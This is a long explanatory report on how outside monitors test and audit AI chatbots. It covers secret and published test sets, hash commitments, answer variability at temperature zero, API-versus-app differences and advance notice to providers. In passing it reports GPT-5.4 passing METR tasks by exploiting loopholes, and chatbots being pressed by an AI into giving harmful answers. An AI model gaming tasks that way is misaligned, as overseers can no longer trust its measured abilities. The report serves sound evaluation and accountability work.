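On request, NewsGuard has given researchers "fresher false narratives and prompts" so they can test the chatbots themselves. It also warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks or months later will probably get different answers, because reliable reporting on the claim has appeared since, the provider has updated the model, or the user's location, subscription or earlier chats differ. NewsGuard does not consider such differences evidence of a flawed audit.

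In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) complained that the report included neither the full set of prompts nor the scoring rules. They ran their own test in April, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The researchers published their prompts in an appendix, *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025).

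The two figures measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues took only five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's report, and they counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim, while NewsGuard also counts answers that repeat a claim with a caveat. NewsGuard is right that timing matters too. Researchers told NPR that a model's answers may improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter its training data, so chatbots may be most likely to repeat a false claim while it is new.

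But if any later test can differ for reasons other than a mistake in the audit, a different result can't show that the audit was wrong. Researchers can use fresh prompts to find out whether chatbots still repeat false claims, but they need the original answers to check whether NewsGuard scored them fairly and whether its 33% figure is right.

Contamination is also a weaker reason for secrecy for NewsGuard than for METR, which reuses its tasks. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, so it could release last quarter's innocent and leading prompts, with the answers, without much harm to the next audit. It has a better reason to hold back the malign prompts. Some of them contain instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards, which others could reuse, and when a malign prompt succeeds, the answer is ready-made propaganda. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in what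 it publishes, because its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* advertises custom testing for AI companies and offers them its catalogue of false claims.

### Auditors who see confidential evidence

A monitor that holds back its test questions still gives the public its methods and some of its data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system in which the public relies much more on the auditor's judgment. They argue that transparency alone can't tell outsiders whether the most advanced AI companies are safe, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. A company may run powerful models that it never releases, or protect its public product well but its stored models badly. Publishing the details could help thieves and attackers, and many readers couldn't interpret them. So they want independent experts to inspect the evidence under confidentiality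 and publish conclusions, much as accountants do with company finances.

They also warn that a finding can be correct about one system and misleading about the company. An auditor might test the best-behaved model in a company's range, for example, or the company might change a filter or system prompt after the test. Their proposal rests on eight principles:

- Audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
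- Auditors examine the whole company, not only individual models.
- Every audit states how much confidence its conclusions deserve.
- Auditors get deep access to confidential information, with safeguards against leaks.
- Monitoring continues after the audit, and conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change.
- Auditors are independent experts who disclose their financial ties.
- Auditors follow standard procedures and document them well enough for another auditor to repeat the work.
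- Reports have a standard structure and make clear what the audit did not cover.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through an API and see limited internal information. They take most of the company's statements on trust, and might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they spend months interviewing staff and checking whether the company follows its own policies. The two highest levels, at which auditors could detect most concealment or even determined deception, are not yet feasible. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

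Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, would probably contain the risk.

Auditors also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to preserve evaluators' privacy. A monitor that sends an unpublished question to a provider's endpoint reveals it to the company with the most to gain from knowing it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. A technical solution is to run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose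 contents neither side can read freely. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

The argument for confidential auditing is strong when the evidence belongs to the company, but much weaker for most independent monitoring. When a monitor asks a chatbot about voting rules, any customer could have received the same answer, so it contains no trade secrets that would justify hiding it. The monitor may still need to keep its questions private or withhold a dangerous answer, but these are reasons to withhold particular items rather than the whole record.

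### What recent guidelines ask evaluators to disclose

Providers and governments have begun to set out what a good report should contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, recommends that evaluators disclose the following, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim that the test should support
- enough about the tasks for readers to see which skills they test
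- the exact system, including its settings, tools and safeguards
- the budget of time, attempts and money
- the methods for drawing out the model's best performance
- the checks for problems such as contamination and refusals

It advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where possible.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain which successes they disqualified and why. Its example is METR's test of GPT-5.4. The model's results first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that it had passed some tasks by exploiting loopholes. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The reviewers' judgment thus roughly halved the estimate, and readers could check that judgment only by looking at what the model did in the disputed attempts. OpenAI does not ask evaluators to publish those records.

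The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of the grader's work if the grader is an AI model. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the settings and the version of the code. Supporters of full publication want a similar record made public, but *Best Practice* only recommends that evaluators keep it.

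| Guidance | What evaluators should disclose | Raw responses | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Purpose, methods, model, settings, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | No request to publish | No policy requested |
| Brundage and colleagues | A public summary of scope, level of assurance and conclusions | Auditors document evidence so that another auditor can repeat the work | Companies can correct facts in drafts, but no policy for errors in published reports |
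| OpenAI | Claim, tasks, system, budget, methods, validity checks | No request to publish | No policy requested |
| International network | Objectives, settings, uncertainty, signs that the model knew it was in a test | Keep full logs, with no request to publish | Document problems and consider rerunning the test, but no public policy |

None of the four recommends that evaluators publish raw responses as a rule or have a public policy for correcting errors. The lack of a correction policy is a gap even for people who favour confidentiality, because a monitor can announce and explain a mistake without releasing its test. The word "transparency" can make the guidelines sound more demanding than they are. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency", although the post proposes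 keeping a large part of many tests private.

### Who checks the auditor?

If a monitor publishes only conclusions, readers have to trust that its questions were sound. If the questions in the 2023 ChatGPT study had been private, outsiders might never have noticed that every number in them was prime. OpenAI considers wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts and missing files common enough that evaluators should check for them every time. A private test can have all these faults, and fewer people can notice them.

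Auditors also have their own interests. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They say today's AI evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would gain work if the market for audits grew.

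Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. This would be a serious check, but the body doesn't exist, and they expect it may take time to build. They estimate that even an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at least twenty times what the AI Watchman project would pay to put weekly questions to three models for a year, so small monitors could hardly afford an audit. In the meantime, a monitor with a private test can earn trust in several cheaper ways.

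### Committing to a secret test with a salted hash

A monitor can keep its questions secret for now and still prove later that it fixed them before it saw any answers. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Brundage and colleagues mention commitments as a way for companies to prove they haven't secretly altered an AI system, and the method works equally well for a test set. The monitor hashes the test together with a "salt", a long random string like the one that keeps outsiders from guessing a redacted passage.

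1. The monitor puts the questions, the correct answers and the scoring rules into one file and stops editing it.
2. A program generates a random salt of 32 bytes.
3. The program places the salt in front of the file's contents and computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole. In symbols, c = H(s + T), where s is the salt, T is the file and "+" means joining them end to end.
4. The monitor publishes c, with an outside timestamp, before it sends the first prompt.
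5. It stores the salt and the file safely and keeps both secret while it runs the test and reports the results.
6. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the salt and the file. Anyone can join them, compute the hash and compare it with c.

If the hashes match, the questions, answers and scoring rules are the ones the monitor fixed at the start. To cheat, the monitor would need a different file and salt with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256.

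The salt matters because test sets can be easier to guess than they look. If a monitor always uses the same wording and picks 10 claims from a public list of 50, there are about 10 billion possible selections, and a provider could hash each one until it found a match. With the salt, the provider would also have to guess 32 random bytes, which have about 10^77 possible values.

A commitment fixes a test, but it doesn't make the test good or prove that the responses are genuine. A dishonest monitor could also commit to ten tests, run them all and reveal only the one with the most dramatic result. To rule this out, monitors can number their commitments in a public register and account for every one. They also have to keep the salt and the exact bytes of the file, because the commitment can't be verified without both.

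### Samples, delays and second auditors

A commitment does not let readers judge the questions today. To allow that, a monitor can publish a random sample and keep the rest private. It first hashes every question separately, each with its own salt, and publishes the list of hashes. A random number that nobody could have predicted, such as a later lottery draw, then decides which questions the monitor must reveal, so it cannot pick its best ones.

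Even a small sample can expose a serious fault. If 25 of 500 questions are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. The 2023 mathematics test used only primes, so any sample from it would have contained only primes. A small sample would probably miss a fault in only one or two questions, but such a fault would also affect the average less.

The private questions can later help check for contamination, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends. If a new model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. This works only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Choosing the public questions at random makes that likely, whereas METR's public tasks included all of its AI research problems.

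Delayed release suits monitors that write new questions for each round. They can publish the old questions and responses once the next round is under way, so readers have to trust the headline result only until then. Delayed release is harder for monitors that track a trend, because they need to reuse the same questions. They can replace a few questions at a time, running the old and new ones together for one round to see whether the change affects the scores.

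Some material is too dangerous to release even years later, and a second auditor may be the only check on work that uses it. NPR's work with NewsGuard was a modest version of such a check. NewsGuard supplied the false stories and fact-checks and questioned the chatbots, and NPR scored the answers itself. NPR could therefore catch scoring mistakes, but it relied on NewsGuard to choose the stories and collect the answers. A fuller check would let the second auditor inspect the questions, regrade the stored responses and resend some of the prompts. Resending prompts requires access to the old model, which is why Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions have replaced it.

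## What a published record can prove about a model that has changed

A monitor's full record can settle some disputes about a model that nobody can test any more, such as whether a score or an average is right. It is weaker evidence of why an answer changed or whether the public would have received the same answer. It also can't show on its own that the monitor kept every result. A new test can also be inconclusive, because even an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request.

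### The same request, sent twice

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how often this happens. They had planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, but first the model had to pass consistency tests. They preregistered the pass marks, meaning they fixed them in advance, so that they could not lower them after seeing the results. The model failed, so they published a study of the failure instead.

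In one test, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct, and Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates. When they repeated some of the measurements, the estimates typically changed by only 0.007, but the typical correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order both times. For most problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so the judge gave them almost equal estimates, and tiny changes were enough to reorder them.

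In another test, the judge ranked ten solutions per request. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of the requests again, byte for byte. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 of the 100 did. The model name, the reason for stopping and every other detail they recorded about the responses were the same both times, so a monitor that checked only those details would have missed the difference.

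Zhu and Zhang at first called this "overnight drift", which implied that the provider had changed something between the two days. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two rounds from the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of rankings, and two rounds from different days on 80.0%. A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. A gap between days therefore made no measurable difference, and a monitor that compared only one day with the next could have reported a change that never happened.

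The 78% figure exaggerates the problem for most monitors, because swapping two neighbours in a list of ten counts as a complete mismatch. In the same 100 pairs of responses, the judge picked the same best solution 95 times and put 98.6% of the pairs of solutions in the same order. Small disturbances should affect a simple count of refusals less often than a ranking of near-equal items, but monitors still have to measure how often their own tests are affected.

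### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Zhu and Zhang had set the temperature to 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token. Responses can still vary at this setting because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234 and rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1230, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240.

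*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order of additions varies. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch because this is faster than handling them one at a time, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. The software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches to keep the processors fully occupied, so the same request can go through its additions in a different order. The resulting rounding differences are tiny and usually have no visible effect. But they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

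To show the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

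The fix makes models slower. In a trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, another program for running language models, and also names varying batch sizes as the largest cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also affect responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

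A single new answer is weak evidence that an old one was misreported. If a monitor published a refusal in March and a critic gets a normal answer to the same prompt in June, both may have reported accurately, even if the provider changed nothing in between.

### How precisely a monitor can identify a model

Zhu and Zhang propose a three-level scale on which every evaluation would report how firmly it can identify the model it tested. The weights in the table are the numbers a model learns in training.

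| Level | What the monitor knows | What the monitor can claim | How often repeated rankings matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model's name | How the endpoint behaved during the test | 78% in the next-day test |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider says it keeps fixed | The weights were the same, but answers may still vary | 88% for a DeepSeek model with a constant deployment code |
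| L2 | The hash of the weights, on the monitor's own computer, with batch-invariant routines and fixed hardware and software | Answers repeat much more reliably while the computer is quiet, which the monitor must check | 99% when quiet, 89% when busy |

Many careful monitors work at L1 and may expect too much from it. If the provider keeps its word, a fixed snapshot rules out new weights as the explanation for a changed answer, but the systems around the model can still change. As Zhu and Zhang point out, Anthropic warns in its documentation that such changes can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" under a fixed model identifier.

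Some providers also return a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the set-up that produced the response. Zhu and Zhang sent their 100 requests repeatedly to four providers and found that the code helped little. Mistral and Qwen always left it blank. OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day, and responses with the same code agreed no more often (85%) than responses with different codes (88%). DeepSeek always returned the same code, yet 12% of its rankings differed.

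The L2 result surprised Zhu and Zhang, who had expected batch-invariant routines to make the answers repeat exactly. When they ran eight other streams of requests on the same computer, mismatches rose from 1.3% to 10.8%, about the same rate as on the commercial services. A heavy load can therefore cause variation of that size, but they tested only one model on one set-up, and the result doesn't show that load is the cause at any particular provider.

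Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can reach L2 for Claude or ChatGPT, because the companies don't release the weights. For these products, a monitor can name the snapshot, repeat part of the test on the same day and publish how often the results disagree. Averaging repeated results also makes them more stable. Zhu and Zhang estimate by simulation that two averages of five rankings each for the same request would be identical 98% of the time.

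### When the model is gone

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) checks a study after much of it could no longer be repeated. From 30 May to 11 June 2026, Sarkar asked eight open models to list the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, several times each, and ranked them by how consistently they repeated their own lists. When Sarkar tried the models again on 17 August, the company hosting them had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in the ranking.

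However, Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and used them, along with the study's logs, to audit seven claims and assumptions. Only one of the seven remained strongly supported.

| Claim or assumption | Result of Sarkar's audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Held up, staying last in 99% of resampled rankings |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent model | Not supported, since it kept first place in only 68% |
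| The ranking doesn't depend on how Sarkar merged repeated measurements | Four of the eight models' results changed under another reasonable rule |
| Results settle after a certain number of runs | True before the final run in 80 of 98 cases or 50 of 98, depending on how one reads a single setting |
| DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models are inaccessible | Withdrawn, because the test program's time limit may have cut them off |
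| A consistent list is a correct list | Not supported |
| Others can rerun the study | False within ten weeks |

Sarkar resampled the rankings about 10,000 times, each time drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ranking the models again. If a model's position changes often, it depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The supposed winner had results for only three prompts, while the second-place model had 22.

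The merging problem arose because Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once. Models repeated their lists perfectly in 27.6% of cases under one rule for choosing between the measurements, and in 20.5% under the other. Neither rule is wrong, but the study had not recorded which one it used.

Sarkar's corrections are good evidence for keeping raw responses. They overturned claims about models that nobody could query any longer, and Sarkar says half the paper would be impossible to check if only summary files had survived. As in Ballı's study, though, the author rather than an outsider found the errors.

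Later readers of an archive can't recover a detail that the monitor's program didn't save, as the DeepSeek claim shows. Sarkar's program stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so some of these failures may only have been slow answers. The log recorded both the same way, and the DeepSeek model is no longer on the service to be retested. Sarkar withdrew the claim and left the cause open.

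All eight models in the ranking were open, so someone with enough hardware could download the withdrawn ones and run them again. But this would be a new test on a different set-up, and Sarkar can't prove that the host had served exactly those weights. When a company retires a closed model, outsiders can't rerun it at all. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

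### When a gap between two dates is a change

Even a complete record from two dates may not show that a model changed. Suppose a monitor sends 400 prompts in March and gets 80 refusals (20%), then sends 400 again in June and gets 100 (25%). A journalist could truthfully report that refusals had risen by a quarter, even if the model had not changed.

The standard error gives the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between two such samples:

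SE = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.0295

The gap of 0.05 is about 1.7 standard errors. If the model had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time. Researchers usually ask for a gap of about two standard errors, which an unchanged model would match or exceed roughly 5% of the time. So the gap alone doesn't establish that the model changed, but it doesn't show that the model stayed the same either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 25%, the monitor would need about 1,100 responses on each date.

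A monitor that follows many topics needs a stricter threshold for reporting a change. The AI Watchman project tracks 421 topics. If it collected 400 responses on each topic and no model changed, about 38 topics would show a gap of 1.7 standard errors or more by chance, and those topics would be the most likely to attract attention.

The calculation also assumes that the responses are independent. If the monitor asked 40 questions ten times each, the ten answers to one question would probably resemble each other, so the 400 responses would contain much less information than responses to 400 separate questions.

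Raw responses can strengthen the evidence that a model has changed as well as weaken it. Suppose a monitor sent the same 400 prompts on two dates, and refusals rose from 80 to 100. The model might have refused the same 80 prompts again and 20 new ones. If the model had not changed, a prompt that switched would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and the chance that all 20 would switch towards refusal is about one in a million. Alternatively, 60 of the old refusals might have become answers and 80 of the old answers become refusals, in which case the increase is only about 1.7 standard errors. Readers can't distinguish these cases if the monitor publishes only the two refusal percentages.

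Even the one-in-a-million record would not reveal the cause. The provider might have updated the model, added a filter or changed the system prompt.

### Whether the monitor tested the right product

Sometimes a provider accepts that the responses are genuine but objects that they came from the wrong product. Anthropic did this in autumn 2026, after Innovating for the Public Good published its test of voting information.

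By late October, the test had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. In the October sample, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors across all questions. In one example from Bot Mutiny, Claude listed registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

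Anthropic argued that the API may have left some of Claude's safeguards inactive, and the non-profit replied that it had checked answers from the web version and found them comparable. Anthropic also told McQue that it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice. API requests don't normally include those instructions.

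Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but the company did not show that its website gave better answers to the same questions, which it could have tested. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.51% of conversations in a one-week sample concerned elections or voting. That figure helps to estimate how many people might have seen an error, but not how often the website made one.

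The non-profit's reply is more direct because it refers to an actual comparison, but that comparison was internal. Readers would need to know how many questions it covered, whether it took place before or after Anthropic changed the instructions, and how close two error rates had to be to count as comparable. Gardner promised a full methodology with the final report in November. The most useful evidence would be the paired answers from sending the same questions by both routes on the same day.

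Other research shows that neither side can assume they know the answer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had chatbots put one of two AI models' names next to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini's 98% of the time on the ChatGPT website, but only 53% of the time through the API, which was indistinguishable from chance.

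Lehr and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the website's system prompt, which is widely believed to tell the model that it is ChatGPT. When they added one line saying this to the API requests, the preference returned to 94%. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured the name "GPT" in only 0.2% of cases. An authentic record of the original API responses would therefore have given a badly wrong picture of the website. If the record had included the request bodies, readers could at least have seen that the line was missing.

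A Canadian audit found that the gap differs between companies. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) used an AI model to press chatbots for harmful material over several turns. They ran 420 conversations, 60 for each combination of product and route.

| Product | Harmful answer through the API | Harmful answer in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
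| Claude | 2% | Also refused reliably |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% |

The gap is about 2.7 standard errors for ChatGPT and about 0.6 for Gemini, calculated by the method used for the refusal rates. Both figures are somewhat overstated because the audit repeated each test up to three times. ChatGPT's app therefore probably behaved differently, while Gemini's results are consistent with no difference.

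Steel and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's lower rate came from extra safeguards in the app or from a difference in models. They found that the app was running different models from the one they had tested through the API, mostly a smaller version and sometimes a more powerful one. They had also reached the APIs through OpenRouter, the forwarding service, which adds another possible source of variation.

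Since the gap between API and app results can be large or negligible, a monitor can't apply a standard correction to API results. A monitor that tested Claude through the API can say so, and can check a random sample of the questions in the app before making claims about what voters see.

### What a hash leaves open

A hash and a timestamp show that a file has not changed since a certain date, but they don't show that the provider sent its contents. A monitor could invent a response, save it in the right format, hash it and have it timestamped, and every later check would succeed.

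The encrypted connection to the provider also does little to prove to outsiders that a published response is genuine. It assures the monitor that the response came from the provider's endpoint and that nobody altered it on the way. But in an ordinary connection the two ends share the keys that protect the messages, so the monitor alone could have produced a transcript that an outsider couldn't tell from a real one.

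Whoever controls the file can rewrite the details in a response, so those details don't prove which model produced it. Even an honest monitor may be unsure which model answered, especially if the request went through a reseller. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tried to recognise related models from the token counts that endpoints reported for 30 texts. The method sorted all 12 practice pairs of endpoints correctly. Only six of 12 new pairs returned enough data to score, and the method recognised two of the four related pairs among those six. Chen also warns that a dishonest reseller could easily falsify the counts.

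A hash also can't show what the monitor left out. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 20%, and a monitor runs a 400-prompt test ten times but publishes only the highest result. On average, that result will be about 23%. Every response in the file is genuine and every hash matches, yet the published rate is too high. A researcher can also inflate the rate by accident, by discarding a run that "looked broken" and keeping another with a less obvious fault.

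Finally, a hash can't replace the file itself. Zhu and Zhang published their derived data and the hash of every raw file, but they offer the raw responses only on request, subject to a review of the providers' terms of service. Readers with only the public files can't check how the derived data came from the responses.

### Ways to make a record more convincing

Preregistration is the easiest remedy for missing runs. Before the test, the monitor publishes the prompts or a commitment to them, the number of requests, the dates, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a result. Readers can then compare the record with the plan. Zhu and Zhang's program counted every attempt before sending it, so that failed attempts could not be left out of the count. Their main study lists 52,574 responses, 413 failed connections and one attempt with no recorded outcome, which add up to the 52,988 attempts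 they report. They also disclose and explain the 11 occasions on which they excluded data.

A fixed plan also prevents a monitor from choosing the most convenient measure after seeing the results. Zhu and Zhang could have described their 100 repeated requests as 78%, 95% or 98.6% consistent, depending on the measure. They had committed to the strictest one and reported a failure.

But a precise plan can still be poor. Zhu and Zhang set their pass marks without a trial run, and none of the commercial services they later tested came close to 99% agreement. They estimate that a trial with about 2% of the requests would have revealed this. Preregistration also relies on honesty, because a monitor can run the test privately and register the plan after seeing the result.

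Having a second party collect responses in parallel protects better against invented or missing responses. A university group could, for example, send the same prompts as a newsroom on the same day from its own account, and each could publish the hash of its file before seeing the other's. The two files won't match word for word, so the groups have to compare rates. If a model refuses 20% of the time and each group collects 400 responses, their refusal rates should differ by more than 5.5 percentage points only about one time in 20. A larger gap would be a reason to look for a fault in one of the records or a difference in how the provider treats the two accounts.

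ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also tested election answers that autumn, but it used different questions and scoring, so its results can't confirm that Claude gave any particular answer, or that it was wrong one time in three. They do make it more believable that chatbots often get election facts wrong. ISD found that 12% of responses to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, close to the 13.9% that Innovating for the Public Good reported for voting logistics. However, ISD judged that all of those 12% could mislead a voter, about twice the non-profit's figure of 5.9%.

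Parallel collection roughly doubles the cost of the requests, and it has to happen while the model is still available. It also won't catch a mistake both parties make. If both had used the API for the voting test, matching results would not have answered Anthropic's objection.

Providers could remove most of the doubt about a response's origin by signing it. A digital signature is a code that the provider computes from a message with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the signature covered the request, the response, the time and the model snapshot, a monitor could not invent or edit an answer without detection. Readers could still check the signature years after the model was retired, as long as someone had kept the public key and the exact bytes the provider signed.

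A signature would prove which response the provider sent, but not which weights produced it, because the snapshot's name would still be the provider's own claim. It also wouldn't stop a monitor from dropping runs. Providers could number each account's responses in sequence so that gaps would show, but a monitor determined to cheat could open a second account. Signing also requires the cooperation of the companies being tested, which may not want to authenticate embarrassing answers. A second party can collect responses in parallel without their permission, so this is the better choice for a serious accusation against a model that may soon disappear.

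## Whether providers should see findings before the public

A second group of testers can confirm how a model answers, but only the provider knows which version was running, which filters were on and whether it had already planned a fix. Some monitors therefore give advance notice by showing the provider their findings before publication. Critics object that this gives the company time to prepare its defence, or to fix the model and so remove the evidence, before its customers know about the findings.

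### The arguments for and against notice

Providers can catch factual errors that outsiders would take weeks to find. An OpenAI engineer who saw the rejected programs from the 2023 ChatGPT study before publication might have spotted the formatting marks in minutes. A provider can also look up a response in its logs and say whether a safeguard was active. Anthropic and the non-profit behind the voting test disputed that point in the press.

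Notice is also fair to the companies a report names, because readers see the accusation and the answer together. And it can reduce harm, because only the provider can fix the chatbot. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong date, it misleads more of them every day until the provider corrects it.

The same urgency counts against a long notice period. Marsh (2024) reported in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* that the first round of a German study of election answers ended on 12 August 2024. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September and Brandenburg on 22 September. If the researchers had waited 30 days for comments, they would have published on 11 September, after two of the three votes. If they had waited the 90 days that Google's security researchers give software companies, they would have published on 10 November, after all three.

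Giving notice also reveals to a company who is testing its models. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that AI developers' terms of service let them suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. Promises of legal protection for people who report flaws were often too weak to reassure researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen did most of their interviews in early 2024. They describe the power that companies hold and don't show that companies punish monitors for giving notice, but a small monitor that depends on one account still has reason to worry.

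The most awkward objection to showing providers the findings first is that a provider can correct only the answers to the tested questions, then truthfully tell journalists that the finding does not reproduce. Microsoft did something close to this with Bing after NPR showed it the failed questions. This can happen without bad faith, since an engineer who receives a list of 30 failures will naturally start with those 30.

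Even a monitor that wants to give notice may not know whom to tell. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that people who test software for security holes have settled rules about whom to inform and when, but AI researchers have none. A flaw in a model that many companies use through an API affects all of their products as well as the developer's own. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, which would include a process for settling disputes over whether a reported flaw is real. Longpre and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing standard forms for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes at every provider with legal protection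 for the people who use them, and a shared system to pass each report to all the companies it affects.

### What happened when AlgorithmWatch told the companies

*Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a German study by AlgorithmWatch, became a test of whether models' answers change after companies see the findings. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, wrote 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions. Between 29 July and 30 September 2024, it collected 598,717 responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It sent the companies its findings about the 1 September elections, then checked answers about the 22 September election in Brandenburg and found that only Microsoft's had changed.

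| Product | Route | Measure | Before the 1 September elections | Before or around the 22 September election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Chatbot | Questions blocked | About 35% | About 80% |
| Gemini | API | Inaccurate answers | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | API | Inaccurate answers | About 30% | About 30% |
| GPT-4o | API | Inaccurate answers | About 14% | About 14% |

The monitor measures the chatbots, tells the companies what it found, and measures again. Every company received the findings, so there is no control group to show how Copilot would have performed if Microsoft had not been told.

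Microsoft also had other reasons to act. Marsh's article made the first results public before the September votes, so the company faced bad publicity as well as a private message. When Marsh asked for a statement, Microsoft replied that it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems, and it may have tightened Copilot's filters on its own schedule. AlgorithmWatch believes its research improved the safeguards, which is plausible, especially since Microsoft was the only company that worked with the researchers and gave them usage data, but the timing alone can't establish it.

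The lack of change at Google and OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks, because AlgorithmWatch could collect answers automatically from the Copilot chatbot but had to use the API for the other models. If OpenAI had added a filter to the ChatGPT website in September, the study would have missed it. Google told Marsh that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, and that it could not reproduce the answers there. AlgorithmWatch also found that Gemini blocked election questions very effectively in a browser, so Google had little left to fix there. But AlgorithmWatch reasonably asked why Google did not apply the same safeguard to the API, given how often the answers were wrong.

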